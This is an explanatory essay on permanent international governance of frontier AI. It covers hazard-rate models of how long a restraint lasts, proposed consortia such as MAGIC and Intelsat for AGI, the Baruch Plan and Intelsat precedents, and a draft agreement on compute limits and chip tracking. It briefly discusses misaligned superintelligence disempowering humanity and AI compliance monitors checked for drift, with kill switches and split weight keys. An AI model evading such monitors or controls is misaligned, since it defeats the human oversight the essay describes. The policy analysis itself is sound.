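# Permanent AI governance through an international monopoly, chip controls and AI-enforced compliance

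## What would it take to end the danger rather than postpone it?

Permanent AI governance is the idea of placing the most dangerous kinds of AI development under worldwide rules that last as long as the danger does. Most proposals to restrain AI would only pause or slow development, to give researchers and governments time to prepare. A more ambitious approach would give one international body the sole right to build the most capable systems, build chips that block prohibited work, and use AI systems to detect violations. Supporters hope this arrangement would become harder to break the longer it lasted.

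The rules would apply to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems at least as capable as any yet built. Several developers want to go on to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). People use the term loosely, but here it means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do, at least as well and as cheaply. This is a demanding definition, close to the one in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at all intellectual tasks.

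The central worry is misaligned AI, an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains why this worry is hard to dismiss. Automated training produces a modern AI system's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, and no one can edit those numbers by hand to give the system a chosen goal. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might permanently disempower humanity, so even one, built by anyone anywhere, would threaten everyone. Experts disagree about the odds. In a 2023 survey the paper cites, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

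If one system is enough, the number of possible builders matters. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) quoted an estimate that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather the computing power for a state-of-the-art model. As an illustration, if 30 developers each had an independent 1% chance per year of building a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 26% in the first year and 95% over ten years. These figures are not a forecast, because real developers copy one another's methods and so their risks are not independent, but they show why restraining only the most careful developers achieves little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

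Would-be regulators mostly focus on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which an agreement monitors, licenses or bans training. There is no agreement on where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, only four of which name a figure. The strictest of the four would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and the two loosest above 10²⁷, a thousand times more. A fixed threshold would also become too high over time, because on past trends the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year.

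### How long a restraint lasts

Any restraint can fail. A member state may walk out, inspectors may miss a secret data centre, or someone may find a training method so cheap that the controls no longer catch it. The hazard rate is the chance per year that an arrangement which has held so far fails. Write it as h(t), where t is the number of years since the start. The chance that the arrangement is still standing after T years is

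S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

An arrangement's chance of survival shrinks exponentially with the total hazard added up over all the years, because the chances of surviving each year are multiplied together. With a 2% chance of failure each year, the chance of lasting fifty years is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. The formula does the same with slices of time much shorter than a year.

If the hazard stays at 2% a year, the cumulative hazard after 50 years is 1, and the chance that the arrangement has held is 37%. After 100 years the cumulative hazard is 2 and the chance is 14%. Over a long enough period, even an annual risk that few people would call reckless makes failure almost certain.

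If the hazard starts at the same 2% but halves every ten years, the total hazard over all future time is 0.02 × 10 / ln 2, or about 0.29. The chance that the arrangement never fails is therefore about 75%. The table compares these two cases with two others that look nearly as reassuring at first.

| Hazard rate | Holds for 50 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2% | 37% | 14% | about 2 in a billion | 0 |
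| Starts at 2%, halves every ten years | 76% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Starts at 2%, halves every ten years down to a floor of 0.1% | 76% | 72% | 29% | 0 |
| Starts at 2%, falls as 1/(1 + t/10) | 70% | 62% | 40% | 0 |

The hazard in the last row also halves in its first ten years and heads towards zero, but it falls ever more slowly, and its total over all future years grows without limit. A regime can end the danger only if its hazard falls fast enough for that total to stay finite. To have a chance of meeting that condition, a regime would have to be self-entrenching, meaning a system of rules whose operation lowers its own hazard rate over time.

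Even in the 75% case, half of all the risk the regime will ever face falls in its first decade. If the hazard began at 10% instead, the chance of never failing would drop to 24%. If it began at 2% but took thirty years to halve, the chance would be 42%. A failure of the arrangement need not lead to catastrophe, because states might catch a violation and repair the damage before anyone finishes a dangerous system.

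The formula is standard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, apply it to existential catastrophe (human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss) and prove the same condition, that long-run survival is possible only if cumulative risk is finite. Their further conclusions are awkward for anyone who favours restraint. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on the level of technology. Stopping at any level with a positive hazard therefore makes catastrophe certain in the end, while moving faster through the dangerous levels lowers the total risk or leaves it unchanged. In a revised version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) add that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

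But that result concerns speeding up everything at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that holding back particular technologies while advancing protective ones may do more for safety than any change in the overall pace. They also treat separately the case where the danger comes from developing something new, as in a series of risky experiments. Stopping can lower that risk, because the later experiments never happen. Training a possibly misaligned superintelligence looks much more like a risky experiment than a background danger that the world has to live through. The objection still applies to any restraint so broad that it also halts protective technologies.

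### Three ways the hazard might end

The least drastic way to end the danger is to solve the underlying problem during a pause, since the restraint then has to hold only until the problem is solved. At a constant hazard of 2% a year, a pause has a 67% chance of lasting twenty years and, as given earlier, a 37% chance of lasting fifty. Scher and colleagues take this approach. They would lift their halt once the field of AI alignment (the study of how to give AI systems the intended goals) has a years-long record of solving its problems, experts agree that the methods work, and a globally monitored project is ready to proceed carefully. They think this could take decades, and they concede that the agreement may not last as long as the world needs it.

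Knowing when the danger has ended is a separate problem. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that companies with money at stake would work to satisfy the letter of any condition for relaxing the limits, whether or not the risk had gone, while others might work just as hard to keep the limits after AI had become safe. Finke recommends postponing the question. A new organisation would draft the conditions during a first phase of five years, which could be extended by two years if the parties could not agree on them.

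A second possibility is that the regime becomes permanent. Some writers hold that nobody should ever build AI beyond certain levels, and an agreement based on that view would contain no exit condition. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives such an agreement some support, because states generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that makes no provision for withdrawal, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. But a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can reopen the matter, and Finke names a likely one, in which a state outside the agreement gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members have. Declaring the agreement permanent does not change the hazard rate, so this route still needs the finite sum in full. Another drawback is that the ban might continue long after someone had made it unnecessary.

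The regime might instead be temporary. Its members would build advanced AI themselves, jointly and slowly, while the ban on everyone else gave them time to be careful. Forethought favours a version of this in which the project holds at least a short-term monopoly and eventually builds superintelligence. Its draft treaty is explicitly interim, to be replaced within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. Under this approach the ban would not have to hold forever, but the project itself could build the misaligned system it exists to prevent.

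### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument that some technologies demand this kind of control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, "unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade.

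The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present world order. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law. No mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states when their security is at stake. People's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

Bostrom considers four remedies. Stopping technological development in general is unrealistic and would itself be a disaster, though giving up particular lines of research can make sense. Changing human motives offers only partial protection. The other two are preventive policing strong enough to stop almost any individual and global governance strong enough to bind states. Which are needed depends on who can cause the danger. Bostrom counts a race to build superintelligence among the cases where a few powerful actors face bad incentives,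 because the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless. Such cases call for global governance. If the cost of frontier AI keeps falling until small groups can build it, policing becomes necessary as well. Bostrom gives a severe illustration of what that could involve, in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the feed, and officers intervene when it flags something suspicious.

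With AI, a catastrophe could happen even if every developer meant well. Bostrom notes that when many actors can each take a step alone, the chance that at least one does approaches certainty as their number grows. This holds even if they all share the same goals, because one of them will misjudge the danger.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether surveillance and global governance of this strength would be worth having overall. But he argues that the capacity for control would have to exist in advance, because it takes years to build and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. He accepts that building it, even on standby, creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism".

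### The second hazard

The calculation should also include that risk, the chance each year that the restraint holds and becomes the disaster. The most common fear is capture, in which some of those an institution should serve, or an outsider, gain control of it for their own ends. Suppose the hazard of the restraint failing starts at 2% a year and halves every ten years, as before, and add a constant 0.5% annual chance that it becomes the disaster. The chance of getting through a century without either falls from 75% to 45%, and over unlimited time it goes to zero. Both hazards have to shrink, but a measure that lowers one can easily raise the other. Removing every exit can help the arrangement last, but it also makes leaving harder for members who want to leave because a tyrant has taken it over.

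The essay *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that a dominant institution with uncontested military and economic superiority could use AGI to preserve almost any set of values. Lock-in means an event after which an important feature of the future is very unlikely to change. If the institution chose its values badly, its stability would be an existential risk. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse in this respect. Without an agreement, they argue, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close and controllable. It is a weaker defence of permanent rules, because a temporary halt would also prevent that outcome.

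### What the three instruments would do

An exclusive consortium, an international body whose members ban all frontier AI development outside it, would reduce both the number of developers and their reasons to hurry. Hausenloy and colleagues propose one that would start with models no more capable than existing ones, prove them safe before slowly expanding, and stop whenever the proof failed. Outside the consortium, members would prohibit training above a compute threshold and lower it as methods improved. With no rival close behind, the consortium could pause, and Forethought thinks that even pauses of a few months at the critical stage could be hugely valuable. Whether one developer is safer than many also depends on how often it makes mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether states would agree to the ban.

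Chip controls would aim to reduce the chance that cheating goes undetected. Parties to any ban need to verify that the others are keeping it, but rivals hesitate to open their laboratories to one another. A hardware-enabled mechanism, a function built into a chip or its casing that reports or limits what the chip does, might make that unnecessary. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes placing a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor could certify that a model took less than a given amount of compute to train, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also block a forbidden training run, or shut the chip down if the owner skips a regular update. These controls would not depend on the threat of punishment, which terrorists may ignore and powerful states may resist. Nobody has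 yet built the full design, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security.

An AI compliance monitor, which checks whether people, firms, states or other AI systems obey an agreement, would address the slow decay of the institution itself as human officials retire, lose interest or take bribes. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes how an institution could instead align an AGI with a constitution, store copies of it in several places, and periodically reload the original to check that the working versions have not drifted. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that institutions run this way could last for millions of years. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes, more modestly, that the AI agents a state deploys should follow its instructions except where these would breach a designated treaty.

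These monitors would have to be reliably aligned, and *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to ensure that. A regime founded before that problem is solved would have to spend its first decade, when it is most likely to fail, relying on human inspectors and whatever chip controls were ready.

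## What would an international monopoly on frontier AI look like, and has anything like it existed?

Two detailed designs for an exclusive consortium, MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI, differ in membership and pace. MAGIC would be open to every country and would advance only as fast as it could prove its systems safe. Intelsat for AGI would be an American-led coalition that aimed to stay well ahead of everyone else. Nobody has tried either design. The closest precedents are a 1946 plan for international ownership of dangerous nuclear work, which never took effect, and Intelsat itself, which held a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade.

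### MAGIC

Hausenloy and colleagues want their consortium, MAGIC, to be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. In 2023 they suggested banning training runs outside it above 10²⁴ FLOP. They also sketch a version with two thresholds, in which national authorities would monitor and audit training above the lower one and prohibit it above the higher one. Cloud-computing companies, which already track the size of their customers' jobs, would enforce the limits in each country, and governments would check one another's enforcement. A follow-up proposal, *Taking control* (2023), would also have MAGIC help enforce its own monopoly by making it responsible for preventing illegal development elsewhere.

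The case for a single project, instead of several supervised laboratories, rests more on removing rivals than on the need for oversight. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that a system can gain dangerous abilities during training, so an audit of the finished system would come too late, and someone has to watch the training itself and be able to stop it. This is a good argument for constant oversight, but inspectors could in principle provide that in five laboratories as well as in one. Five competing laboratories would still have reasons to hurry, even under close supervision.

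MAGIC's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, then one of the world's largest models, and look for designs that people could understand and whose limits they could predict. One candidate is "cognitive emulation", which would imitate human reasoning in the hope of making a system's limits predictable. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence so far that safer designs work. They also point out that humans have human-level ability and have not caused human extinction. This shows that human-level ability need not be catastrophic, but it doesn't help much in judging a superintelligence. If MAGIC could never prove its models safe, it would stay at its starting level and the ban outside it would in practice be permanent.

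The facility would be among the most secure on Earth. Its sensitive computers would have no connection to outside networks. Scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives and risk prison if they disclosed secrets. Non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar projects after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a possible site, partly because it has strong relations with both the United States and China.

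They cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, as evidence that secrecy on this scale is possible. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. But according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs, Soviet spies obtained information there that the Soviet Union used to develop its own bomb.

Leaked safety research could be dangerous too. If MAGIC found a way to get the same ability out of a smaller, less opaque model, anyone who applied the method to the largest models might make them far more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries.

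This caution is in tension with the promise to share the benefits. Under the MAGIC proposal, the first benefits are expected to be scientific results from narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Giving a medical discovery to one more country costs almost nothing, so every member could have it. If MAGIC later built safe general-purpose systems, members would also share the profits. To limit leaks, only a few people would work on the most advanced research, even though many countries would take part in the ban.

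Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a single centre might slow down safety research, which usually benefits from a variety of approaches. As a fallback, they propose a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though the network would be harder to secure. They expect the arrangement to grow out of national bans in the United States and a few other countries. They give no voting rules and do not specify who would decide whether a proof of safety was good enough, even though that decision would control everything else MAGIC did.

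### Intelsat for AGI

The Intelsat for AGI plan is most specific about voting rules. Writing for Forethought in January 2026, William MacAskill set out the plan and attached a draft treaty. Its central idea, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is that other countries need real influence over only a few decisions, while the United States runs the project day to day. Forethought describes most of the series as work in progress and does not plan to take it further.

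There would be nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Taiwan and China could both become ordinary members. He accepts that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions.

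The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half in proportion to population. Investors, including companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries would have votes. Every country with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board of governors.

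The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the development. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to build a lead that left room for pauses. MacAskill acknowledges that this would make AGI arrive sooner, but says he would gladly accept that in exchange for more control over when to stop and start. MAGIC, by contrast, would refuse to scale up until it had its proof.

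Members would agree not to train above 10²⁷ FLOP, a much looser limit than MAGIC's. A member could exceed it with the project's approval, as long as inspectors could verify that the new system was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The monopoly would therefore mainly cover systems that could speed up AI development.

A country outside the project could keep its good standing by respecting the same threshold and not attacking members. In return, it would get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and the right to trade in AI-related products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that lost its good standing would lose all of these benefits. Members would get further benefits, including the ability to buy the most advanced chips.

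### What the United States could decide alone

Most decisions would need only a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Suppose the United States wants to deploy a new model the project has finished, which counts as a major decision. If every share carried a vote, the United States would start with 52% and need another 14.7 percentage points. The other eight founders have 15% between them, so if they all agreed, the total would be 67%, just enough. If one of them refused, the United States would probably have to find votes among the other members.

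Shares held by companies carry no votes, though, and this may change the result. If the two-thirds vote counts only voting shares, the United States could pass it alone whenever other countries hold 26 points or fewer. For example, if companies bought the whole 23% on sale, the 52 American points would make up 67.5% of the 77 held by countries. The other founders and the countries in good standing would start with 25 points, so the United States would need another country's votes only if other countries bought more than one point of the shares on sale.

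The requirement that six of the nine founders agree is therefore the more important safeguard. The United States would need the support of five other founders, and any four founders could block a major decision. If the eight smaller founders held equal stakes, four of them could do this with a combined 7.5% of the equity. MacAskill includes the six-founder rule in his description of the plan, but his draft treaty has only the two-thirds vote. If negotiators kept the draft wording, the United States might be able to make even the major decisions alone.

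| Decision | Requirement | Could the United States do it alone? | Could the others do it without the United States? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a larger training run within the agreed safety policy | More than half of the votes | Yes | No |
| Deploy a new model | Two-thirds of the votes and six of nine founders | No | No |
| Decrypt the model's weights | Six of nine founders | No | Yes, if six of the eight agreed |

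The first row is the most worrying for safety. MacAskill's list of major decisions includes choosing the company, setting limits on the AI's values, deploying a model and releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but not starting a training run. A general safety policy for development would need two-thirds of the votes, but within that policy the United States could apparently order a riskier run over the objections of every other member. How much this matters depends on how strict the policy is.

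Voting rules would also mean little if the United States could seize the project once it had built AGI. To guard against this, MacAskill would put half of the computing power in other founding countries and give the leaders of every founder access to kill switches in the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. These measures would make a seizure harder, but half of the chips would be on American soil, and they would need the decrypted weights to run the model. The kill switches would also have to keep working even if the government that controlled the building wanted to disable them.

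### Projects that claim no monopoly

Other international projects would build frontier AI without stopping anyone else from doing so. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025), a memo published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent, data and computing power, but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. The memo puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Countries without frontier models of their own would have to depend on American or Chinese ones, or limit their use of AI and fall behind.

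The partnership's members would pool resources to share the cost of frontier AI. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and the leading computing cluster about $20.6 billion. The European Union already plans five large facilities with more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. The partnership would concentrate its work in a few core sites. Members would contribute money, computing power, data or talent and receive licences to use the results. The partnership would not try to match American spending, and Abecassis and colleagues think it "need not dominate the frontier" to give its members bargaining power and more secure access to AI.

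The purpose of this project is sovereignty, so its members don't need to ban rivals. It could worsen the danger that a monopoly is meant to address, because it would add another frontier developer. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible project would attract scarce researchers and push competitors to behave better. That could offset the added risk, but only if the partnership is good enough to compete. Such a partnership might also help bring about a monopoly. MacAskill suggests that America's allies could threaten to build their own AGI together if the United States refused to share control.

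Hausenloy and colleagues cite two scientific projects as models for MAGIC's exclusivity. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has the Large Hadron Collider, and the 35 nations behind ITER are building a fusion reactor in France that no single country could replicate. But these projects are exclusive because their machines are so expensive, and no treaty forbids a rival collider or reactor. Expense would not keep an AI consortium exclusive for long if the compute needed for a given level of ability kept falling.

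### The Baruch Plan

A proposal much closer to MAGIC appeared within a year of the first atomic bombs. The US government asked a group of consultants to study how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal led the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its leading scientific voice. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, sent their report to the secretary of state on 17 March 1946. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* started from the principle that nations must not be free to carry out intrinsically dangerous nuclear activities (Atomic Archive). It proposed that an international authority own and run the dangerous plants, and saw "no prospect for security" in a treaty that outlawed the weapons and relied on inspectors (quoted in HistoryCentral).

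The American negotiator Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), calls for an International Atomic Development Authority with control over everything from uranium mining onwards. The Authority would own or manage all dangerous activities and license the rest. Only it could do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it had to know more than anyone else to recognise misuse.

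The monopoly was also supposed to make cheating easier to spot. An inspector who finds a national uranium plant has to work out whether the owner wants electricity or bombs. If only the Authority could lawfully run such plants, Baruch argued, anyone else's would be an "unambiguous danger signal". Similarly, under a complete ban, any large AI training run outside the consortium would be a violation, whatever its purpose. Intelsat for AGI would lose some of this advantage by licensing exceptions, since inspectors would have to examine what each approved system was learning to do.

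The Authority would have spread its plants and stockpiles around the world, which created the danger that a country would seize a plant. Baruch estimated that such a country might have a bomb within twelve months, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. He wanted punishment to be swift and certain, and insisted that no country should be able to veto it. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had avoided the subject of enforcement so as not to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

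Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban nuclear weapons first and then discuss how to make sure everyone obeyed. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would dispose of its bombs only once the controls were working. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. American officials believed that their bombs balanced the Soviet army in Europe. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly.

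On 30 December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the plan never came into force.

Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Soviet documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin was flexible about wording, and in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international control within the Security Council system. But he had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The UN dissolved the commission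 in 1952, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, created in 1957, was much weaker than the proposed Authority, as *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* recounts.

Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) studied this period for lessons about other dangerous technologies. It concluded that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, 2023). According to further extracts in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics help such schemes become official policy. By 1946, the world had seen what an atomic bomb does to a city, whereas a dangerous AI system might give no such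 demonstration before governments had to act.

The Baruch Plan is good evidence that a government with a decisive technological lead may offer to give it up, at least on its own terms. It also shows that one determined rival can stop an agreement. It provides no evidence about how long an international monopoly would last, because the Authority it proposed was never created.

### Intelsat

Intelsat was a real monopoly of this kind, and its history also shows how one can end. In 1962 the US Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) emphasises how quickly the project then advanced. The United States, several European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in August 1964. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every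 continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The United States could have built a system alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and needed foreign ground stations. It kept control by allocating votes according to each country's expected use of the system, which gave it 60.1%. On fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5% of the votes, which required some European support. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after sixty days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, most decisions were unanimous. MacAskill's rules for AGI follow the same pattern, with a guaranteed American majority and a few decisions that require allied consent.

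In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to negotiate permanent ones later, when its technological lead would probably be smaller. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote and moved management of the system from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, in a transition that lasted until 1979.

| Date | American share of the votes | Rival international satellite systems |
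|---|---|---|
| 1964, interim agreements | 60.1%, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5% | Members could not set up regional systems |
| 1973, definitive agreements | No more than 40% | Permitted after consultation with Intelsat |
| 1996 | 19%, among 139 member countries | Several in operation, with some American restrictions still in place |
| 2001 | Intelsat became a private company | Open to competition |

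Even at its height, Intelsat was less exclusive than MAGIC would be. *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996), a report by the US Congress's auditors at GAO, describes it as essentially an international monopoly, but one that left room for domestic satellites and some other systems. Armed forces had their own satellites, and undersea cables always carried part of the telephone traffic. The Soviet Union set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971, though it stayed small.

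Under the 1973 agreement, anyone who wanted to set up another international system had to consult Intelsat to make sure the new system would not cause the organisation "significant economic harm". Negotiators had chosen the word "significant" as a compromise, and the agreement never defined it, according to a legal analysis on the website of JAXA, Japan's space agency.

National policy protected the monopoly more than this clause did. For many years the United States authorised no other American company to run commercial international satellites. In 1971 it told AT&T, its dominant telephone company, to split transatlantic traffic roughly evenly between cables and satellites, so that Intelsat would not lose too much business to cables. By the 1990s, 71% of the national bodies that invested in Intelsat also decided which satellite companies could operate in their countries.

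The monopoly had made economic sense when satellites were risky and expensive and nobody knew whether they would be profitable. *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry* (Hecker, 2005), testimony for GAO, describes how falling equipment costs and growing demand then made private global systems possible. In 1984 President Reagan declared that competing systems were in the national interest. The new companies could not at first connect to public telephone networks, but under American pressure Intelsat gradually agreed that increasing competition would not significantly harm it. In 1988 PanAmSat became the first private company to start launching a global system. Fibre-optic cables, which carried calls without the delay and echo of a satellite link, reached 37 countries that year and nearly 100 by 1996.

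By then *Towards Competition in International Satellite Services*, a paper by White House economists, could find no natural reason for the monopoly to continue. The main barriers left were artificial, such as Intelsat's tax exemptions and governments' reluctance to license its rivals. Intelsat's members had also come to see its structure as a handicap, because needing agreement among so many countries made it slow to react to the market. Intelsat announced in 1999 that it would become a private company and did so on 18 July 2001. Four private investors bought it in January 2005.

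Counting from the interim agreements, Intelsat held its privileged position for twenty years before the United States, its most powerful member, turned against it, and it remained an intergovernmental body for almost thirty-seven. No member had to break the treaty, because the United States used procedures it already contained. Intelsat's chance of ending in any given year seems to have risen as it aged, whereas in a self-entrenching regime that chance would have to fall. One case cannot establish a general rule, but the causes were not peculiar to satellites. The technology became cheaper, an alternative appeared, and the Cold War rivalry that had made the project worthwhile for the United States ended.

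How much this should worry supporters of an AI monopoly depends on what its members would lose by giving it up. Competition in satellites lowered prices and endangered nobody, so governments had little reason to defend Intelsat once it had done its job. Members of an AI consortium who believed that a rival project could kill everyone would have a far stronger reason to keep their monopoly. But they would also be far more tempted to leave. Forethought notes that satellite communications are worth about $23 billion a year and AI already more than $600 billion, and that AGI would matter much more to armed forces. Intelsat is therefore useful evidence about how to found an international monopoly quickly and how one decays when its members lose interest, but not about whether states would keep one going out of fear.

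## How would everyone else be kept from building frontier AI as it gets cheaper?

Intelsat lost its privileged position partly because satellites became cheap enough for private companies to launch their own. An AI monopoly would face the same pressure, probably much sooner. Its members would have to stop everyone else from training frontier models even as more and more people became able to.

A draft agreement published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets out in detail how governments might prevent frontier AI development. It would stop frontier training everywhere, including in the United States and China, which would run the agreement through a joint council. The agreement would not create a consortium, but an exclusive consortium would need much the same measures to enforce its monopoly.

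### Limits on training

The agreement would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in 2025, used about three times that much compute. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and compute is the best proxy they have. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit and released many of them for download. The agreement couldn't recall those models, so it would ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further, to prevent large improvements.

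Developers could still carry out training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP if they submitted their code and data in advance, used only techniques on an approved list, and got written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The agreement's technical body could pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval.

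### Finding and tracking the chips

Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Under the draft, anyone with more than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, or the equivalent in other chips would have to keep them at a declared and monitored site. They would still own the chips and could go on running existing models. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴.

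Authorities would search for the largest clusters first. They would start monitoring those with more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those with more than 1,000 by the tenth day and those with more than 100 by the hundredth. Reaching the remaining clusters would take about two years, although the draft's legal text gives countries only 120 days to declare everything.

Large data centres are hard to hide. One H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a big site needs transmission lines that satellites can see. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters to check that nobody had converted them into data centres. To find smaller clusters, they would rely on sales records, interviews with technicians, sting operations and payments to owners who hand in their chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s,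 but are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

New chips would be easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk about an earlier version of the agreement, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories make the main processors for AI chips. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy the chips or chipmaking equipment, which would give them a reason to join.

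Inspectors at the declared sites would check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. One way to prevent such training is to slow the connections between groups of chips, because large training runs need the groups to exchange much more data than running a finished model does. But this would stop working if someone found a good way to train over slow connections. Chips that enforce the limits themselves might one day replace much of the inspectors' work, but Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors on site.

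### What would happen to violators

A country that suspected another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, and the accused would have five days to answer. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the council could order an inspection, and the accused would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The council could respond to a violation by requiring more monitoring, making the country give up chips or calling for sanctions.

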